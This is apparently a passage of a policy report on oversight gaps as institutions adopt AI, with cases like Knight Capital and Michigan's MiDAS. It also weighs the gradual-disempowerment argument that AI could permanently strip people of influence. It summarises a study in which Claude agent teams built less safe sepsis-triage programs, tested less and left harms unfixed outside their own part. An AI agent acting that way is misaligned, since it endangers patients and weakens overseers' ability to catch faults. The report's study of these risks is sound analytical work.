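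Since then, exchanges have added circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large price move. They pause trading in a single stock when its price leaves a set band. They also halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The single-stock rules have worked less smoothly. On 24 August 2015 they halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard for traders to value funds that held the halted stocks.

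Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A tax or benefits agency could use a simpler automatic response. If it normally refuses 30 percent of claims, its software could stop whenever more than 360 of the last 1,000 decisions are refusals, because chance alone would almost never produce so many. Stopping is useful only if someone is available to find out what went wrong before the software restarts.

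### New software on old code

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm had written new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that day. The code reused a marker that had once switched on a trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight's programmers had moved the part of the software that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and they did not retest Power Peg afterward.

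A technician then installed the new code on seven of eight servers. When orders with the marker reached the eighth, it ran Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal to stop. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had set these up as alarms or acted on them. As the losses grew, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

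The danger came from the interaction between new and old code, which nobody had tested. No single change was dangerous, and each person who made one could reasonably have thought the job was done. Wrapping old systems in new code creates many such interactions, and AI will add to them if it lets institutions change old systems more often.

Knight could have prevented the accident by deleting Power Peg or having a second technician check the servers. But the most reliable safeguard is a limit that works even if nobody understands the fault. The SEC, which fined Knight $12 million, found that the firm had no adequate automatic control on its total exposure. A rule that blocked all new orders once the firm's holdings passed a set value would have limited the losses whatever the cause. A pension agency can similarly cap the amount its software may pay out in an hour.

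### Unclear responsibility

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' and treated many discrepancies as possible fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, then treated the lack of a reply as evidence against them. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and collected it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed the cases.

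| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff who worked on a case seem to have prevented some errors, although they may also have received easier cases. Even so, about 10,000 people were wrongly accused in cases that staff had worked on. Contractors had built the system, managers had approved its rules and employees handled the cases it passed to them, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the people it accused had committed fraud. Victims spent years in court over who was liable, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

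Shabad argues that even a complete log of a system's inputs and outputs may not show who understood a decision or who accepted responsibility for it.

Teams of AI agents can fail in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The same model worked either alone or as a team of nine, with one manager and eight programmers who each wrote part of the program.

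Teams chose less safely, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by 59 percentage points, or about 17 of the 28 cases. For two weaker models, it fell by 5 points or less. On another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, so a model's ability doesn't predict how well it will behave in a team.

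The researchers then looked for the cause in records of the agents' work. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did. When they found that it would harm patients, they were also less likely to fix it, because the fault lay outside their own part. Across the sepsis runs, these differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams. They explained much less of the gap in the news task.

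Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part, often helped, but results varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with written safety requirements. The study tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently. It also used another Claude model to classify the agents' behavior.

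Michigan's experience and the AI experiment both suggest that an agency should name one official who must check the results of the whole process and can stop it. If AI agents do the work, one of them can have the same duty within the team, but the official should see the results directly rather than through that agent's report.

### Rules for fully automated decisions

The European right against automated decisions covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so an institution can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Regulators have long held that a token approval doesn't count, but outsiders can seldom tell whether an approval was token. Green criticizes such laws for encouraging agencies to add a superficial human step.

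The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 ruling on credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German scoring company SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The court rejected that argument for scores on which a bank relies heavily. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get a detailed explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

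The ruling helps when one output dominates the decision, but lenders can still argue that a score was only one factor among several. A better rule would apply to any system that substantially affects the outcome, no matter who signs the decision. Canada's directive on automated decisions comes close, since it covers federal systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace it. Such broad coverage burdens agencies with assessing many harmless tools, so the directive sets lighter duties for decisions with smaller effects.

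### Dependence on suppliers

An institution can suddenly lose an AI system for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers could not reverse the order, no matter how carefully they had supervised the models.

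An agency that loses its AI system for 19 days can take months to recover. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a week and decides them all with AI, but its staff can decide only 2,000 a week without it. After 19 days, about 21,700 claims are waiting. If the restored system can handle 11,000 a week, the agency needs another 22 weeks to clear them. Managers under that pressure may be tempted to switch to whichever model is available without testing it.

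The best protection against losing a model is a second one, from a different supplier, that the agency has already tested on its own cases. A model that runs on the agency's own computers is harder for a supplier to withdraw, though the agency must then maintain it. EU rules already require banks to keep tested plans for leaving suppliers that support their critical functions. Spare models don't help if an order or a security flaw affects all of them, so an agency also needs enough skilled staff to handle its most urgent cases, such as those of people who would otherwise miss a rent payment.

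### When each gap is widest

These gaps open at different times. The timings below are inferred from how each gap works, because nobody has measured them over a whole transition.

| Gap | When it is probably widest | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting authority | Early | The institution has added a machine but hasn't settled whose order stands |
| New software on old code | At every changeover | Old and new parts meet in combinations that nobody has tested |
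| Unclear responsibility | In the middle | Staff, suppliers and AI each handle a part of the decision |
| Rules for full automation | In the middle | People still sign most decisions but change few of them |
| Approval without judgment | From the middle onward | The AI is right so often that reviewers stop looking |
| Speed | Once machines respond to other machines | A chain of reactions can finish before anyone sees it |
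| Loss of skill | Late | The people who learned the work without AI have left |
| Supplier dependence | Late | Staff can no longer take the work back |

Better AI closes some of these gaps and widens others. A review that Kahn and her colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The late gaps also make each other worse. If an agency's supplier disappears in the second year, the agency can give the work back to its examiners, but by the fifteenth year it may have few examiners left who can do it.

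### Whether sharing decisions is safer

People and AI together sometimes do better than people alone. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign that readers had missed something, were no more common with AI support. The trial didn't test AI alone.

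On harder reasoning tasks, a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone. In another trial, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a highlighted spot at a glance, whereas checking a diagnosis means redoing most of the reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, an examiner will get more from software that points to a passage in a medical file than from software that drafts the whole determination.

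In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, perhaps because they could tell when to trust it.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The two together have an error rate of

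*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*w*.

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the errors and spoils 2 percent of the correct answers.

| Machine's error rate alone | Error rate with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.5% |

When a reviewer who would be wrong 8 percent of the time alone checks the first machine's decisions, the pair makes fewer errors than either would separately. But adding the same reviewer to the third machine more than doubles its error rate. The benefit of review could fall even faster in practice, because reviewers probably correct a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

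Average error rates don't account for how serious the errors are or how much each reviewer knows. A reviewer who stops one catastrophic mistake may be worth having even if they introduce many small ones. An Australian aged-care assessor who has just visited someone's home has information that the funding tool lacks, so the power to overrule it could prevent mistakes. A clerk who sees only the file that an AI has already processed has less to add, and might prevent more errors by closely studying a small sample of its decisions.

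## Whether slow adoption weakens the gradual disempowerment argument

An agency that finds an oversight gap can usually still close it. The gradual disempowerment argument is that a whole society could permanently lose the ability to make such corrections, even if no AI system tries to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) traces the loss to ordinary incentives. Companies, governments and individuals each replace people with AI because it works better or costs less, and nobody intends the combined result. If institutions take decades to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would seem to have plenty of time to prevent this.

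### The six claims

The argument has six steps and covers the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues don't sort the steps by how much they depend on speed, so the right-hand column is this report's inference.

| Claim | Does it depend on speed? |
|---|---|
| The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | No, it describes the present |
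| People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work and thought | No, it describes the present |
| If the systems need people less, people will have less influence, and the results may drift away from what they want | Partly: influence depends on how far the need falls, but people can correct a slow drift more easily |
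| Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Partly: regulators can keep up with slow changes |
| Problems in one system make problems in the others worse | Partly: it matters most if problems spread faster than people can fix them |
| If several systems go wrong together, people could permanently lose control of resources and events, and perhaps the means to survive | Yes: people have to respond while they still can |

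Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that the economy is largely people producing things for other people. They cite figures from the United States, where labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI could compete with people in nearly all mental work, which would leave workers fewer jobs to move to.

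The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on a sudden advance in AI, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. But slow adoption could give people time to stop the process before the loss of human influence becomes permanent.

### Why governments need their citizens

Governments serve citizens partly because citizens can vote them out, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that governments can't function without their citizens. Citizens pay taxes, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Even a dictator needs people to serve in the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Citizens also work as officials, who apply the law with some discretion and can question an instruction they think is wrong.

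AI could make governments less dependent on people. Suppose taxes on people's earnings and spending provide 80 percent of a government's revenue. A policy that reduced those earnings and spending by 10 percent would cost the government 8 percent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits later provide 80 percent and taxes on people only 20 percent, the same policy would cost it 2 percent. Armed drones and surveillance software could also reduce the number of soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order.

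Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their reason to look after citizens.

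The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so it may matter which comes first. A country that secures its citizens' rights before AI revenue arrives might do better than one that waits, which is a reason to want a slow transition. The comparison could also understate the danger, because oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and AI might fill those roles.

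### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay rich, or get richer, but lose their share of influence. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income today, but their income then grows by 2 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 percent, mostly through AI companies that build things for one another. After 30 years, people are 81 percent richer but receive only about a tenth of all income. In this future, elections continue, but politicians ask AI what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law means.

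In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet their basic needs. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, or a government that no longer needs them might treat them as a nuisance. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Evidence about AI in today's institutions bears mainly on relative disempowerment. An examiner who stops reading AI drafts has lost effective authority, but this doesn't threaten anyone's basic needs if the drafts are good. Relative disempowerment is also harder to notice, because services may improve as it happens.

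### Whether people could respond in time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He reasons that a gradual loss of power would be visible as it happened, and that people would by then understand it better than they can today and could use advanced AI to help them respond. If an AI system or a small group tried to seize power suddenly, however, people might not see the danger until it was too late, and they would face a powerful opponent.

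He also doubts that everyone would lose power. Somebody would still own the AI companies and lead the governments, so he expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that if AI reliably did what people wanted, the disempowerment of all humanity would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This is an important correction to the claim about humanity as a whole, but a benefit claimant would lose influence whether everyone lost power or a few people kept it.

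One reply is that people may not notice a slow change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have ceded authority, and suggests tracking control over many years. This seems feasible in an agency. Suppose one plants 200 errors a year to test its reviewers, who catch 80 percent at first and two percentage points fewer each year. The agency couldn't distinguish the first year's decline from chance, but it could after about five years of decline. Slow change therefore gives people more time to detect a problem, but only if somebody runs the test. Otherwise, each new group of managers may treat the level of control they inherit as normal.

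Another reply is that the people in charge might keep only formal authority. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit gives the example of the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has hardly any say over the money. Another commenter objects that kings lost their power through rebellion, execution and overthrow, which they would certainly have noticed. The example shows that formal authority can outlast effective authority for centuries, but it is poor evidence that the loss goes unnoticed, since Charles I fought a civil war to prevent it. However, an overworked examiner has less reason than a king to resist, because handing over the decisions makes the job easier.

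Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't correct an AI system that was taking their power. Kulveit answers that if a government's AI served the institution, the humans in charge would end up approving whatever the AI proposed. If it served particular leaders instead, a republic could become a personal dictatorship. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that leaders might see the loss coming and accept it in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI takes over, in which case better warnings wouldn't help.

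Kulveit's essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, replies that people expect each system to make up for the others' failures. They assume that the state will support workers who lose their wages, and that culture and democratic institutions will correct the state if it stops responding to citizens. But all of these safeguards could weaken together as each system comes to need people less. If the economy, culture and the state each had a 10 percent chance of failing people, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 percent if the failures were independent, but 10 percent if a single cause made them fail together.

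A rescue can also create a new dependence, because people who live on state payments have less power over the government than people whose taxes support it. Davidson suggests that the state could instead give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't need new payments each year. Kulveit points out that they would still need the state to protect their property. If nobody needs their labor, people who lose their investments can't earn the money back as a worker could.

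Davidson also asks why systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep each other doing so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that one system can influence another for the worse as easily as for the better, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both politicians and public attitudes. Nobody has measured whether the harmful or the helpful influence would be stronger.

### Competition in courts and tax agencies

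Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist replacement by AI to lose out to those who accept it. Their reasoning applies much better to banks than to courts or tax agencies, which have no competitors. A court that keeps human judges won't go bankrupt, though it may have a long backlog.

For governments, Kulveit and colleagues name rivalry between countries, lower costs and greater control as reasons to adopt AI. Rivalry is a much stronger reason for armies than for courts, because slow courts are unlikely to get a country conquered, though they may drive away some investors. The rapid automation of Swedish parental benefit showed that costs matter even without a rival. But a legislature can choose to pay for human judges without being replaced by a competitor.

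The desire for control may be the most worrying reason to automate government. Officials can build up independent power, take bribes or refuse instructions on moral grounds. A government that controls its AI could avoid all of this, so a ruler who wants obedience has a reason to automate the courts and agencies that limit their power. A government's monopoly does not protect against this, and the ruler could make the change quickly.

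Taxpayers and litigants could also push these institutions to automate. Suppose AI makes appeals so easy to write that a tax agency with enough staff for 10,000 a year receives 30,000. It would have to hire more people, let cases wait or use AI to decide them. Competition between companies that want to pay less tax would then affect the agency indirectly.

The argument is therefore weaker for courts and tax agencies than for companies and armies. A country can keep people in charge of its courts and tax agencies, and the disadvantages would probably be tolerable, but it has to choose to do so.

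### Conflict, resistance and uneven adoption

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leave out conflict, which can slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing.

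Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI. The change could come before the technology does. For example, a mass movement might persuade governments to halt AI development.

Recent events partly support him. A Dutch court stopped the SyRI fraud system, and American researchers' organizations won their case over the canceled humanities grants. In both cases, people challenged a system that had caused or threatened visible harm. People would find it harder to organize against examiners who gradually stop reading drafts, because there is no specific system to oppose and no date on which anything changed.

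Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but they expect AI to help governments predict and suppress it. This answers Jedlička only for the late stages, after a government has automated much of its police and army. Before then, the government still depends on people who may sympathize with the protesters. Jedlička concedes that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

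His other main criticism is that countries will adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that all of humanity would lose influence in the same way. But Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that countries that hold back could fall behind, and the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least influence.

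How serious that is depends on how much holding back slows a country's growth. If growth is half a percentage point lower each year, after 50 years the economy will be about 22 percent smaller than it would have been, which a rich country could tolerate. If growth is five percentage points lower each year, the economy will be about 91 percent smaller, and the country may be unable to defend itself. Keeping human judges and benefit examiners probably reduces growth by something much closer to half a point, but keeping people in charge of all business and military decisions could reduce it far more.

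### Damage without replacement

Kulveit and colleagues see the danger in institutions that no longer need people. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI can ruin an institution even without replacing its staff. They also expect financial pressure to lead to replacement, but the damage they describe starts with ordinary use.

They think AI weakens expertise because people who rely on it to think for them get less practice and pass less knowledge on to colleagues. They think it also removes chances for someone to stop and object. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. They also think AI isolates colleagues who would otherwise argue, learn from each other and develop a shared purpose.

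Hartzog and Silbey ask readers to imagine a tax agency that demands $100,000 because its AI found unpaid taxes, although nobody at the agency can explain how it found them. Officials may still work on the case, but they can't give the taxpayer an explanation to challenge. The false fraud accusations in Michigan show that much simpler software can cause a similar problem.

Slow replacement may offer less protection than it seems to, because the harm could begin when staff start to rely on AI, before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises a related possibility. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing it.

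Hartzog and Silbey call current AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions, a claim that goes well beyond their evidence. In a response summarized in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman argues that they compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, not as they do. The wide differences in how American disability judges rule, for example, arose without AI. Sweden's heavily automated agencies still function, but their systems follow written rules, so they don't test the claim about AI whose reasons for a decision nobody knows.

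### A fast country and a slow country

A country can adopt AI slowly and still lose the ability to reverse course. Imagine two countries, Swiftland and Slowland, each with a benefits agency that employs 10,000 examiners and decides 10 million claims a year. Swiftland hands 90 percent of the decisions to AI within five years. It keeps 2,000 trained examiners to decide the remaining claims and check samples of the AI's work, and it has the legal power to take the decisions back. Slowland takes fifty years to hand over the same share, but it doesn't replace examiners who retire, and eventually nobody on its staff can decide a claim without AI.

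Sixty years after both countries began, a new version of the AI starts wrongly refusing 3 percent of the claims it decides, or 270,000 a year in each country. If nobody can repair the AI, the number of wrong refusals is

270,000 × (*d* + *r*),

where *d* is the number of years before anyone notices and *r* is the number of years people need to take the decisions back.

The second number depends on how many experts are left. If training an examiner takes two years and each examiner can teach five others at a time, the number of examiners grows sixfold every two years.

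| Trained examiners left | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 0 | Nobody can teach |

If Swiftland's checks reveal the fault in three months, Swiftland needs 2.25 years in total, and the AI wrongly refuses about 608,000 claims in that time. If Slowland notices after three years and finds three retired examiners who can teach, it needs 13 years, and the AI wrongly refuses about 3.5 million claims. Slowland could also let AI train its new examiners, but they would learn the job from the system they were supposed to check.

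Slow adoption does limit the damage from faults that are there from the beginning. Suppose the AI has the same fault from its first day, nobody notices for five years, and its share of decisions rises in a straight line. By then it would have wrongly refused 675,000 claims in Swiftland but only 67,500 in Slowland. The ability to reverse course limits the damage from later mistakes.

Reversibility matters more than speed to the gradual disempowerment argument, which is about permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that definition, Swiftland is not permanently disempowered, even though it has given up most of its decisions. Slowland may be, at least for decisions about benefits, although it took ten times as long.

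A slow transfer can make reversal harder because more of the people who once did the work will have left. If 7 percent of benefit claims examiners leave each year, about 70 percent of the original staff remain after five years, but fewer than 3 percent remain after fifty. Skills can also disappear before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills once they think AI will replace them. A student who expects AI to decide benefit claims in 2040 has little reason to train as an examiner in 2030. Slow adoption therefore weakens the gradual disempowerment argument only if institutions use the extra time to keep training people and testing the AI.

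The thought experiment leaves out the pressure on Swiftland to become like Slowland. Swiftland's 2,000 examiners cost $200 million a year at $100,000 each, and in a good year they find little wrong. A finance minister would be tempted to cut them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could continue: institutions treat human judgment as an expensive delay and delegate more, people lose the skill to challenge the AI systems, and the loss becomes irreversible. A law could protect the examiners' jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such a rule costs, the harder people will try to get around it.

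The example also covers only one agency. Swiftland could return benefit claims to human examiners while the rest of the country ran normally, but it could not easily stop using AI in its army if its rivals kept using it, or across its whole economy. The example also doesn't specify who in Swiftland may order the reversal. If only a minister can, and the wrong refusals help the minister balance the budget, the minister may never order the 2,000 examiners to take over.
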